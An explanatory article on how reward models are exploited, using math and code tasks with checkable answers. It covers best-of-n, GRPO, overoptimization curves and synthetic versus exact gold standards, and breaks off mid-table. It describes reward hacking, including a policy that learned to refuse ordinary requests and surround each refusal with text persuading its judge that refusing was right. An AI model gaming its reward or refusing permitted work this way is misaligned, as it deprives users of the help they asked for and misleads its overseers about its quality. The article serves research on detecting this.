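# Testing how learned reward models are exploited, using math and code tasks with checkable answers

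## What does it mean to test a reward model against checkable answers?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the outputs of another AI system. Developers train it on examples of good and bad work, then use its scores in place of human judgments because people can't read the millions of outputs that a training run produces. The system being scored is usually a language model. Researchers call it the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and reward.

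The reward model's score only approximates quality, so researchers call it a proxy reward. If the reward model is useful, its scores agree with quality on most outputs, but a hard enough search for high scores also finds outputs on which they disagree. A policy that gains reward through such outputs is exploiting the reward model, which is also called reward hacking. To detect this, an experimenter needs to compare the scores with a more trusted standard, called the gold.

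Mathematics and programming problems come with a reference answer or a set of tests, which a short program, the answer checker, uses to mark a response right or wrong immediately. Gold judgments are therefore often inexpensive and clear-cut for these problems, whereas for most kinds of writing they are expensive or debatable. The experiments in this field compare a learned reward model's scores with the checker's results.

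An outcome reward model (ORM) gives one score to a whole answer. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) writes this score as $p = \mathrm{ORM}(q, x)$, the probability that the final answer in response $x$ to question $q$ is correct. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step. Its score, $p_t = \mathrm{PRM}([q, x_{1:t-1}], x_t)$, is the probability that step $t$ is correct, given the question and the steps before it.

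Training labels for an ORM are easy to produce. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school-level word problems. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem and marked each solution right or wrong only by its final answer. A PRM needs a label for each step, and no simple rule supplies one, so in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. To rank whole solutions, they multiplied the step scores, which gives the PRM's estimate of the probability that every step is correct. Other researchers use the lowest score or the last one.

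There are two usual ways to optimize against a reward model. In the first, best-of-n (also called reranking), the experimenter samples n outputs from an unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest score. A larger n makes the sample more likely to include a right answer, but also more likely to include a wrong answer with an inflated score. Cobbe and colleagues found that results improved up to 400 samples per problem and then got worse, which they attributed to solutions that fool the verifier (their term for the reward model).

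Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. One widely used method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) still uses. The policy writes a group of outputs for each question (64 in *DeepSeekMath*), and a reward model or an answer checker scores each one. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each output's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then makes outputs that scored above the mean more likely and those that scored below it less likely. When the scores come from the answer checker, this is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

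### One word problem from start to finish

In one GSM8K problem, Jeff and Brad divide 100 dollars, and Jeff gets four times as much as Brad. The task is to find Jeff's share, and the reference answer is 80. Suppose a policy writes the four solutions below. The first three follow reasoning in model outputs printed by Cobbe and colleagues. The last solution and all the scores are invented for illustration.

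| Solution | ORM score | PRM step scores | Product of step scores | Answer checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brad gets x and Jeff 4x. So 5x = 100 and x = 20. Jeff gets 4 × 20 = 80. | 0.74 | 0.97, 0.95, 0.98 | 0.90 | right |
| Brad gets 100. Jeff gets 4 × 100 = 400. | 0.81 | 0.41, 0.93 | 0.38 | wrong |
| Brad gets x and Jeff 4x. So 5x = 100 and x = 25. Jeff gets 4 × 25 = 100. | 0.35 | 0.97, 0.22, 0.90 | 0.19 | wrong |
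| Jeff gets 4 times as much, and 4 × 5 = 20. So Jeff gets 100 − 20 = 80. | 0.52 | 0.35, 0.60 | 0.21 | right |

Best-of-4 with the ORM picks a wrong solution, whose answer of 400 dollars is four times the money there was to divide. The smaller of the two verifiers that Cobbe and colleagues built actually ranked a 400-dollar solution first. The arithmetic in that solution is correct, but it uses the 100 dollars as Brad's share. Cobbe and colleagues noticed that their verifiers sometimes failed to catch this kind of error, where a quantity is attached to the wrong thing.

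The case counts as a failure of the reward model because a right answer was available to pick. If all four solutions had been wrong, or all four right, the scores could not have changed whether the top choice was correct. For this reason, *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026), in a reranking test with 32 samples per problem, counts only the problems that have both right and wrong samples, 472 of them from GSM8K. The fooling rate is the share of such problems on which the top choice is wrong.

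The PRM in the table does better. Its low score for the claim that Brad gets 100 dollars lowers the product enough for the sound solution to win. But this depends on one score. If the PRM had scored that claim at 0.98, the product would have been 0.91, and 400 dollars would have won again. Real PRMs do make errors of this kind. Lightman and colleagues give an example in which their PRM missed a mistake in a problem about two dog walkers. The policy set up the right equation but subtracted 12x from only one side, and got 2 instead of 5.

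GRPO subtracts the group's mean from each of the same four ORM scores and divides by the standard deviation. The mean is about 0.6 and the standard deviation about 0.18, so the 400-dollar solution gets roughly +1.1, the sound solution +0.7, the lucky one −0.5 and the 100-dollar one −1.4. Training therefore reinforces the wrong 400-dollar solution most. With the checker's verdicts as rewards, both solutions that end in 80 would get +1 and the others −1. Under best-of-n, a scoring error affects one answer, whereas in training it makes the model more likely to repeat the same mistake, so the next batch contains more of it to reward.

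The lucky solution in the last row also passes the check, although its reasoning is nonsense, because the checker reads only the final number. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, had human annotators read the steps so they could count such cases separately.

A programming task works the same way. Suppose the policy is asked for a function that finds the largest number in a list. It writes four versions, the reward model scores each one, and the checker runs the tests. A version gets a reward of 1 from the checker if it passes every test and 0 otherwise, which is the rule *FrontierSmith* (2026) uses for ordinary contest problems. A tidy function that starts its running maximum at zero could get the reward model's top score and still fail the test that contains only negative numbers.

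### Why the comparison is informative

A reward model scores an output using only the question and the output itself, while a checker also has the reference answer. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) define the checker's reward as 1 if the extracted answer is equivalent to the reference and 0 otherwise, and contrast it with a reward model that never gets a reference. An outcome reward model (ORM) learns from such 0-or-1 labels during training, but it has no reference answer for a new problem. So when it gives a high score to an answer that the checker rejects, the error is almost always the reward model's, though checkers make some mistakes too. A program can count these errors across all outputs without human raters.

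Checking the final answer can also expose errors in step scores. If a PRM rates every step of a solution highly and the final answer is wrong, at least one of those step scores must be wrong. Lightman and colleagues used this to make human labelling more efficient. They searched for "convincing wrong-answer" solutions, which their current PRM rated highly but the checker rejected, and sent those to the labellers. A right answer doesn't prove that the steps are correct, as the lucky solution shows.

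Checking answers during training shows whether a policy is getting better at the task or only earning a higher reward, which the reward curve alone can't show. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small policy on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, with a PRM's score as the only reward. They also recorded how many answers were correct. The reward rose above 0.9 out of 1, which would have looked like success on its own, but accuracy stayed below 4%.

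Some experimenters build the flaw into the verifier themselves so they know exactly what they are measuring. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the task is to replace the digits of a string according to a fixed rule and write out a 12-digit result. The flawed verifier that supplies the reward checks only the last two digits, while a separate correctness label covers all 12. Honest solutions and hacks therefore earn the same reward, but the label distinguishes them. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) similarly uses seven verifiers, each degraded at one stage, while an exact verifier scores every output.

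The problems must be hard enough that the policy sometimes gets them wrong, because a problem it solves every time can't reveal a scoring error. GSM8K is now easy for large models. The biggest base model in *DeepSeek-V4* gets 92.6% of it right before any reinforcement learning. Researchers need harder problems to test strong policies, though school problems still work for weaker ones.

### Why anyone still needs a learned reward model

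For mathematics and code, developers have largely replaced the reward model with an exact checker and train on its verdicts. This approach, RLVR, accounts for much of the recent progress in reasoning. But a checker needs a reference answer, and a person who brings a new question doesn't have one, so something else has to choose among the candidate answers. Cobbe and colleagues found that a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that set a model's size), helped by a verifier of the same size, slightly outperformed a model with 175 billion parameters that answered without one. More recently, *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) applied a learned verifier to written proofs. The system kept a pool of 64 candidate proofs per problem, graded each one 64 times, and refined the best. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which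 the top human score was 90.

Step-by-step feedback is another reason. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that GRPO gives every step of a solution the same credit when each answer gets a single 0-or-1 reward. Training then discourages good steps that come before a final mistake and reinforces bad steps that happen to lead to a right answer. Uesato and colleagues found a wrong step in 12.4% of right answers from a policy trained on final answers alone, compared with 3.8% for a policy trained with a PRM. Their annotators disagreed a good deal. The first figure could be as high as 22.8% if only one annotator had to object to a step, or as low as 2.1% if both had to, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

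Step feedback can also improve final answers, depending on the PRM. In *ScalePRM* (2025), policies trained against a PRM that reasons in writing before it judges a step matched or beat policies trained on the checker's verdicts in most comparisons. In one set of results on the 2025 AIME, they scored 22.7%, while the policies trained on the checker's verdicts scored 15.8%. Policies trained against a PRM that scored steps without reasoning first got 12.9% on the same test.

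Some tasks have no checker. A proof has no final number to compare, and a request for advice has no reference answer. *DeepSeek-V4* describes using rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify and, for the rest, a generative reward model, which writes out a judgement against a list of criteria. To measure how much the reward model matters, Yin and colleagues trained two policies from the same 4-billion-parameter base model, one on mathematics with a checker and the other on chat prompts with a reward model. On AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark that reports how often a judge prefers the model's reply to a baseline's, the policy trained with the checker reached 29.9% and the one trained with the reward model reached 61.2%. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, they were nearly level, at 79.8% and 79.2%.

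That near tie gives some reason to expect findings from mathematics to carry over, because a reward model built from human preferences evidently tracks correctness to some degree. It is weak evidence about exploitation, though, because a reward model can guide a short training run well and still fail under a longer or harder search. The chat result also uses a different gold standard from the mathematics result, because the judge that compared the replies was a language model. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has the same limitation on medical and science questions, where it measures exploitation against a panel of AI judges that it describes as "a stronger reference but not ground truth".

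The first question is what tests with checkable answers establish about process reward models: how often they fail, on what kinds of output, and whether the fault lies in the training labels, the way step scores are combined, or the optimization pressure applied. The second is whether any of these findings hold for chat, where reward models are needed most and nobody can count their errors exactly.

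## What changes when the gold is a rule rather than another model?

For most chatbot requests, the natural gold is human judgement. But plotting how quality changes during optimization requires many judgements at many points, and collecting them from people costs too much. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) instead used synthetic gold, meaning judgements from a second, larger reward model. Several later groups copied the design, so much of what researchers know about overoptimization in chat depends on whether one learned model can detect the failures of another.

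### A large reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, an early instruction-following system, as the gold and treated its scores as the truth. The policy wrote two responses to each prompt, and the one with the higher gold score was labeled as preferred. They collected 100,000 of these comparisons, held out a tenth for testing, and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized the policy against a proxy, using both best-of-n and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, and tracked the gold score. Typically, the gold score rose, leveled off and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing.

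A reward model's scores have no natural zero or unit, so Gao and colleagues shifted them to make the starting policy average 0, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1. This makes the curves comparable, but it is still hard to tell how much worse the answers are when the gold score drops by 0.2.

### Measuring how far the policy has moved

The horizontal axis of these plots has to show how hard the optimizer has searched. Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimized policy $\pi$ and the starting policy $\pi_0$:

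$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

To compute the KL divergence, we take the logarithm of how many times likelier each output from the optimized policy has become, then average over outputs. The result is 0 if the policy hasn't changed, and it is in nats if the logarithms are natural.

For best-of-n there is a formula, and the derivation is short. Rank everything the policy might write by proxy score, and let $u$ be the share of outputs that score lower than a given one. A single sample is equally likely to have any $u$ between 0 and 1. The best of $n$ samples has density $n u^{n-1}$, which is also the factor by which best-of-n makes an output at that rank likelier. The average of its logarithm is $\log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u]$, and since $\mathbb{E}[\log u] = -1/n$ for the best of $n$, this comes to

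$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{best-of-}n} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The formula gives 0.64 nats for n = 4, 3.17 for n = 64, and 5.93 for n = 1,024. Each additional nat takes about 2.7 times as many samples, so the points at the right-hand end of the plot take a lot of compute.

The derivation assumes that outputs almost never repeat or tie. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is an upper bound and can be far too high. If a policy can write only two outputs, each half the time, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n gets. For long solutions, which a policy almost never writes twice word for word, the formula is nearly exact. But a selector that only marks answers right or wrong behaves like the two-output case, because it can't rank one right answer above another. So when the answer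 checker selects the output, the "distance" on the axis is only n expressed on a different scale.

With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score under best-of-n follows

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the initial slope and $\beta$ sets how quickly gains turn into losses. The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the gold score peaks at $d = 2$, which takes about 150 samples. By $d = 3$, at about 22,000 samples, the score has lost a quarter of its peak gain. Gao and colleagues settled on this form using experiments with up to 1,000 samples and only then tested it with 60,000, so its fit beyond 1,000 samples was a prediction.

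Reinforcement learning follows a slightly different curve, $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$, and moves the policy much further in KL for the same gain in gold score. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL to compare it with best-of-n. The two methods look much more alike when plotted against the proxy score.

### What the design made it possible to vary

Because the gold model labels data on demand, Gao and colleagues could change one factor at a time. As proxies got larger, $\beta$ fell smoothly enough to predict the peak gold score for a proxy of a given size. Proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started with a higher gold score, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same distance from their starting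 points.

They also proposed an interpretation of the two coefficients. Noise in the proxy wastes part of the search on responses that score well by luck, which lowers $\alpha$ but can't by itself make the gold score fall. They attributed the fall mostly to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data, where its scores stop tracking the gold score.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, rebuilt the experiment with open models, using a gold model with 7 billion parameters and proxies with 7 million to 1.3 billion. In some runs they flipped a quarter of the training labels, because human annotators disagree about that often. To reduce overoptimization, they trained five proxies that differed only in their random seed, and rewarded the policy with either the lowest of the five scores or the average minus a penalty for disagreement.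 Under best-of-n, neither method showed any overoptimization up to 12,500 samples. Running that many samples on 1,000 prompts took about 700 GPU hours.

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a proxy's accuracy, meaning how often it ranks two responses in the same order as the gold, predicts how well a policy does after optimization. It used ten reward models of the same size that differed in how many of their training labels had been flipped. Each served as gold for the other nine, which gave 90 pairs of gold and proxy. Accuracy predicted the results only partly, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, and proxies with similar accuracy could lead to quite different outcomes.

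In one of their plots, the gold score hardly fell as optimization went on when the gold was the reward model trained on clean labels, but it fell for nearly every proxy when the gold was a model trained with 15% of the labels flipped. All ten models had the same architecture and size, so how much overoptimization an experimenter sees can depend on which model is used as the synthetic gold.

Gao and colleagues had already listed two limits of their setup: it can't measure the gap between the gold model and what people actually want, and reward models may resemble each other, so that the proxy and gold models make the same mistakes. Testing for either problem requires a task where the correct answer is also known.

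### Both golds on the same reward models

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* while developing a better benchmark for reward models. They used 14 public reward models, nine ORMs and five PRMs, to score solutions to the 500 problems of MATH500. A policy wrote 1,024 solutions to each problem, so each reward model scored more than 500,000. They judged the selected solutions by two golds, accuracy and Skywork-o1-Open-PRM. They chose the latter, a PRM with 7 billion parameters, because it was the best at picking from 64 samples.

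To turn a pair of curves into a number, Kim and colleagues defined the degree of overoptimization as

$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x) - g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}$$

where $x$ is the square root of the KL divergence, $k$ is the largest distance reached, $f$ is the curve for the gold and $g$ the curve for the proxy. Both are fitted with Gao and colleagues' formula. Their appendix describes a plot whose vertical axis carries the gold score throughout, so $f$ appears to be what the gold would achieve by doing the selecting itself, and $g$ what the proxy achieves. On that reading, $\gamma$ is the share of the possible gain that is lost by trusting the proxy. A value of 0 means the proxy picks as well as the gold would, and 1 means it does no better than taking a single sample.

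This makes $\gamma$ a broader measure than its name suggests. It measures how much gold score is lost by using a proxy, whether because the proxy is uninformative or because it is exploited. An uninformative reward model gets a $\gamma$ near 1 even if the gold score never falls.

These results are for one of the two policies, MetaMATH-Mistral-7B, a model specialized for mathematics. A dash means that Kim and colleagues didn't run PPO with that reward model.

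| Reward model | Type | γ, PRM as gold | γ, accuracy as gold | Accuracy, best-of-64 | Accuracy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM (the gold PRM) | PRM | 0 | 0.416 | 56.2% | 29.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | PRM | 0.307 | 0.457 | 52.8% | 30.2% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | ORM | 0.510 | 0.598 | 46.0% | 29.4% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | ORM | 0.548 | 0.661 | 41.6% | – |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | ORM | 0.667 | 0.736 | 39.6% | 28.0% |
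| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | ORM | 0.663 | 0.752 | 39.4% | 28.8% |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | PRM | 0.634 | 0.757 | 37.4% | – |
| ReasonEval-7B | PRM | 0.668 | 0.772 | 37.0% | – |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | ORM | 0.720 | 0.782 | 37.8% | 27.2% |
| Eurus-RM-7B | ORM | 0.777 | 0.801 | 35.6% | 29.2% |
| Llemma-7B-PRM | PRM | 0.815 | 0.888 | 32.2% | 27.4% |
| GRM-Gemma-2B | ORM | 0.886 | 0.924 | 29.6% | – |
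| Beaver-7B | ORM | 0.971 | 0.970 | 29.6% | 26.8% |
| OASST-Pythia-1.4B | ORM | 0.994 | 0.994 | 26.2% | 26.0% |

The most informative result is in the top row, where the gold PRM itself loses about 42% of the accuracy gain that perfect selection would bring. Its loss measured by its own scores is zero by definition. Tiwari and colleagues later showed that policies can exploit PRMs of this family. A laboratory with only the synthetic gold would have seen no sign of either problem.

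The synthetic gold does, however, rank the other 13 models in the same order as the rule, except that Math-Shepherd and GRM-Llama3 are swapped. Someone who only wanted to choose a reward model would have picked the same one with either gold.

That one exchange may not be an accident. Math-Shepherd is a PRM, and using a PRM as the gold seems to lower $\gamma$ more for other PRMs than for outcome reward models. On average, $\gamma$ is 0.11 lower under the gold PRM than under accuracy for the four other PRMs, and 0.05 lower for the nine outcome reward models. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM has the largest gap, 0.15, and its base model comes from the same Qwen2.5 family as the gold's. Shared errors would produce this pattern, but four PRMs is a small sample. The two versions of $\gamma$ also have different denominators, so the gap doesn't directly measure how many errors the models share.

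Only the Mistral figures can be used to compare the two golds. For the second policy, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, $\gamma$ under the gold PRM is 0.567 times $\gamma$ under accuracy for 12 of the 13 models, to within rounding, and two separate measurements wouldn't give a constant ratio.

Kim and colleagues also asked whether $\gamma$ predicts how useful a reward model is. It correlates strongly with best-of-64 accuracy on MATH500, but that is close to circular, since both come from best-of-n selection on the same problems. The results on a second test set of translated Chinese college entrance exam questions are better evidence, as are the PPO runs, where $\gamma$ under accuracy explained more than 70% of the variation between reward models.

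Across the ten models with a PPO result in the table, the figure is about 75% with accuracy as gold and 61% with the PRM as gold. Without the gold PRM, whose value is 0 by construction, the figures are 79% and 77%, so the synthetic gold predicts training results about as well as the exact one. However, there is little difference to predict, since accuracy after PPO ranges only from 26.0% to 30.2%, and with 500 problems the standard error on each accuracy is about 2 percentage points.

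### Where the two golds disagree about benchmarks

Measuring $\gamma$ takes half a million scores per reward model, so Kim and colleagues looked for a benchmark that would track it with less computation. Such a benchmark counts how often a reward model ranks right solutions above wrong ones. They tried 16 designs, which differ in who wrote the solutions, how many are right and wrong, and how the comparisons are counted.

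The mathematics part of RewardBench, a standard benchmark, pairs one human-written solution with one wrong solution from a version of GPT-4 without preference training. Reward models' scores on it were almost unrelated to $\gamma$, with an $r^2$ (the share of variation explained) of 0.03 when scored by accuracy. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens and the machine-written ones 407, so a reward model could score well by favoring shorter solutions. The best design compared three right and three wrong solutions drawn at random from a pool of different language models, and its $r^2$ was 0.94.

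With the PRM as gold, the same two designs got 0.02 and 0.88. Under the Mistral policy, the $r^2$ is lower with the synthetic gold than with the rule for all 16 designs, by up to 0.11. This is expected, because the benchmarks themselves sort solutions by whether the answer is right. But changing the gold barely changes the order of the designs, with two pairs of neighbours swapping places.

Kim and colleagues warn against designing a benchmark purely to match $\gamma$. One design had an $r^2$ close to 0.9 with $\gamma$ but only 0.74 with PPO results. Another tracked $\gamma$ less closely, but its $r^2$ with PPO results was more than 0.83.

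They then extended the work to code and safety, with nine outcome reward models, and concluded that their findings generalize. The evidence for this is thinner than it is for mathematics. They checked whether scores on a benchmark built in the recommended way correlated with the results of best-of-16 selection, but they didn't measure $\gamma$ or compare two golds in either domain. In code, where unit tests supplied the gold, their benchmark tracked those results better than RewardBench and RM-Bench, another existing benchmark.

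For safety, the gold was GPT-4o-mini's judgment of whether a reply refused or complied, and the $r^2$ wasn't statistically significant. The rank correlation was above 0.6, still better than for RM-Bench, whose scores correlated strongly in the wrong direction. Kim and colleagues attribute the lack of significance to the learned judge's instability. They may be right, but with nine data points, a moderate relationship could easily fail to reach significance even with a perfect judge.

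### A gold judge that the policies fooled as well

A flawed gold matters more in training than under best-of-n, because training can lead a policy to produce responses that the original policy would never have sampled. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as the gold for general chat. The model reasons in writing before scoring each response from 0 to 9.

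Liu and colleagues trained smaller judges, based on Qwen3 models, on the gold's scores to serve as proxies. Non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to output the score directly. Reasoning judges, with up to 8 billion, first learned to imitate the gold's written reasoning and scores, then underwent reinforcement learning. The researchers trained three policies against the judges with GRPO, for up to 1,200 steps.

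With non-reasoning judges, the results looked like Gao and colleagues' curves. Most policies eventually got the maximum score of 9 from the judge they trained against, while their gold scores collapsed. Larger judges delayed the collapse and raised the peak gold score, but none prevented the collapse. A KL divergence penalty didn't help either.

With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold score rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then steeply, to very high values. By the experiment's standard, these judges were successful proxies, because the policy could optimize hard against them without lowering the gold score.

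Liu and colleagues then read the outputs and found that a policy based on Llama-3.1-8B had learned to refuse ordinary requests and surround the refusal with text meant to persuade the judge that refusing was correct. It did this consistently in the 100 or so examples they inspected. They rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to warn it about the pattern, but the judge kept giving these responses high scores.

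The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a chat benchmark with GPT-4.1 as judge, the policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's harder technical prompts. A second policy, trained against a judge that compares two responses at a time, scored 86.2% on those technical prompts using a similar trick.

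Gao and colleagues thought their own policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and they cautioned that their curves might break down once policies could. An 8-billion-parameter policy turned out to be capable of it, and the curve no longer turned downward as theirs had.

Not every reasoning judge led to this. When the judge had 1.7 billion parameters, the gold score still fell, though less badly. It also fell when Liu and colleagues trained the judge by reinforcement learning without the imitation stage, and when the judge had learned from very short reasoning. Agreement with the gold on ordinary responses doesn't explain the difference. A non-reasoning judge of 14 billion parameters, given grading criteria written by the gold, agreed with it slightly better than the 8-billion reasoning judge did (89.7 against 89.3 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement), but policies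 trained against the 14-billion judge still lost gold reward.

Liu and colleagues conclude that a judge needs access to the gold's reasoning to be effective. Their results also fit another explanation. A judge that has learned to reason like the gold probably shares its weaknesses, so a policy that exploits the judge also gets high scores from the gold. The gold can detect exploitation of a cruder judge because that judge has different weaknesses. If this explanation is right, synthetic gold is least able to detect exploitation when the proxy resembles it most.

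### Choosing a gold

A program that compares numbers will reject the 400-dollar answer about Jeff and Brad however persuasive the solution is. Checkers do make mistakes, mostly in reading or comparing answers, but these differ from a reward model's mistakes, so the two seldom fail together. This is the main advantage of exact gold. In synthetic setups, the gold is another model and can share the proxy's errors, so a drop in the gold score is more trustworthy than a rise. If the gold score falls while the proxy score rises, that is at least some evidence that the policy is exploiting the proxy. If both rise, the policy may have improved, or it may have exploited errors in both models.

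Exact gold is coarser, though. It only marks answers right or wrong, so it can't show that an explanation has become harder to follow or that a solution was nearly right. Small changes are lost in the noise, as the PPO results on MATH500 show. A graded gold can detect a slow decline in quality, at least in the respects it was trained to score. But a five-point fall in accuracy means the same thing in every experiment, unlike a half-unit fall in gold score.

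Checking by rule takes little compute, but the savings are limited because someone still has to generate the outputs and run the proxy on all of them. For Kim and colleagues, that meant half a million scores per reward model. A rule saves more compute in training runs whose judges need a lot of it. Liu and colleagues gave their reasoning judges as many GPUs as the policy training, not counting those needed for the gold model's scoring.

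Gao and colleagues' greatest advantage was control, because they trained their own proxies on labels they could produce without limit. Kim and colleagues used public reward models, which differ in size, training data and base model all at once, so their results don't show the effect of any one of these. But control doesn't require synthetic gold, since a checker can also label as many solutions as an experimenter likes. Cobbe and colleagues trained verifiers of two sizes on such labels. Anyone working on mathematics or code can train a planned series of proxies using a rule as gold.

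Rules can also check more than final answers when a task is built around them. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* has a model decide whether to grant access requests and cite its reasons. The access policy covers 124,416 possible situations, few enough for a program to list every minimal set of facts that justifies each decision. The rule can therefore check the model's reasons as well as its decision.

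Nobody can list the good answers to a request for advice in that way, so the case for synthetic gold is strongest there. It provides some measurement on the tasks where reward models matter most. It produced a curve that stayed accurate at 60 times the number of samples used to find it, and on mathematics, where a rule could check the results, it ranked 13 reward models almost perfectly. Anyone who read the outputs in Liu and colleagues' experiment could see what the gold model missed, so an experimenter who has to rely on one can at least read a sample, especially when the scores look good.

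## How often are reward models fooled when they only choose among samples?

Reranking is the mildest way to optimize against a reward model, because the policy stays the same.

### Computing the fooling rate

Suppose a policy writes 16 solutions to each of 500 problems. It gets all 16 right on 250 problems and all 16 wrong on another 100, which leaves 150 problems with both right and wrong solutions. If the reward model's top choice is wrong on 30 of them, its fooling rate is 20%. Its accuracy on the whole set is 74%, but that figure depends mostly on the policy.

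Whether a 20% failure rate is good depends on how other ways of choosing do on the same 150 problems. Random choice fails at a rate equal to the average share of wrong samples, which might be 45%. Majority vote picks the most common final answer without a reward model, so if it fails on 22%, the reward model is barely better than counting answers. The best possible choice never fails on these problems, and its accuracy on the whole set, here 80%, is the ceiling for any way of choosing. Researchers call this ceiling pass@n, or coverage.

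Majority vote is often hard to beat. *AceMath* (2024) tested reward models on pools of 64 solutions per math problem from eight language models, drawing eight solutions at a time. Averaged over seven benchmarks, majority vote got 65.0%. Four general-purpose reward models did worse, with between 61.3% and 62.8%. The best reward model, the paper's own 72-billion-parameter AceMath-72B-RM, got 69.5%. The ceiling, which is the share of problems with at least one right solution among the eight, was 77.2%. AceMath-72B-RM therefore chose a wrong answer on about a tenth of the problems that had a right one. Its fooling rate must be higher than that, because the 77.2% includes problems where all eight solutions were right and it could not choose a wrong one.

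When current models solve nearly every problem, there are few cases where a reward model can be seen to choose wrongly. On GSM8K, the ceiling in the same test was 98.9% and AceMath-72B-RM got 97.2%, a gap of roughly 20 problems. With so few cases, the ranking of two reward models can change with the policy that writes the solutions. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared two PRMs on GSM8K, with eight solutions per problem. The larger PRM did better when a 7-billion-parameter policy wrote the solutions (97.6% to 97.1%), but the smaller did better when a 72-billion-parameter policy wrote them (96.8% to 96.4%). On a harder and broader set of science questions, the larger PRM scored about 6 points higher with either policy.

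### Every k from one pool

To see how accuracy changes with more samples, an experimenter doesn't have to sample again for each point on the curve. One pool of $N$ solutions per problem is enough. Sort them by reward score from lowest to highest, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the solution at rank $i$ is right and 0 if it's wrong. Now imagine drawing $k$ of them at random. The solution at rank $i$ is the top choice if we draw it along with $k-1$ solutions from the $i-1$ below it. The expected accuracy of best-of-k is therefore

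$$\widehat{\mathrm{acc}}_k = \sum_{i=k}^{N} \frac{\binom{i-1}{k-1}}{\binom{N}{k}}\, y_i$$

The four solutions to the Jeff and Brad problem give a small example. From lowest to highest ORM score, they are wrong, right, right, wrong. The ORM picks the top-scoring wrong solution in three of the six possible pairs and a right solution in the other three, so best-of-2 is right half the time. Best-of-3 is right a quarter of the time, and best-of-4 is never right. From lowest to highest PRM score, the solutions are wrong, right, wrong, right, and accuracy rises from 50% for a single sample to 67% for best-of-2, 75% for best-of-3 and 100% for best-of-4.

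Averaging this over problems gives the whole curve. If $c$ of the $N$ solutions in the pool are right, the ceiling for subsets of size $k$ is $1 - \binom{N-c}{k}/\binom{N}{k}$, and a random choice is right with probability $c/N$. Majority vote has no simple formula, so experimenters usually draw subsets and count how often the vote is right.

The curve is least reliable at its right-hand end, because when $k = N$ there is only one possible draw and the result for each problem depends on a single solution. Lightman and colleagues generated 1,860 solutions per problem but showed the variation between subsamples only up to 1,000. Fooling rates at different $k$ are also hard to compare directly, because a larger pool contains a right answer to more of the hard problems. Those problems then count toward the fooling rate, which can therefore rise even as accuracy rises.

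### Why accuracy can rise and then fall

A toy model shows how a rare flaw can spoil a large search. Suppose each sample has probability $p = 0.05$ of being right and probability $\varepsilon = 0.002$ of being a wrong answer that outscores everything else. The rest are ordinary wrong answers, which always score below right ones.

Best-of-N succeeds if the pool has no flawed high scorer and at least one right answer. The chance of no flawed high scorer is $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. From this we subtract the chance that every sample is an ordinary wrong answer:

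$$A(N) = (1-\varepsilon)^N - (1-\varepsilon-p)^N$$

| Samples | Pool contains a right answer | Best-of-N accuracy | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 39% | 2% |
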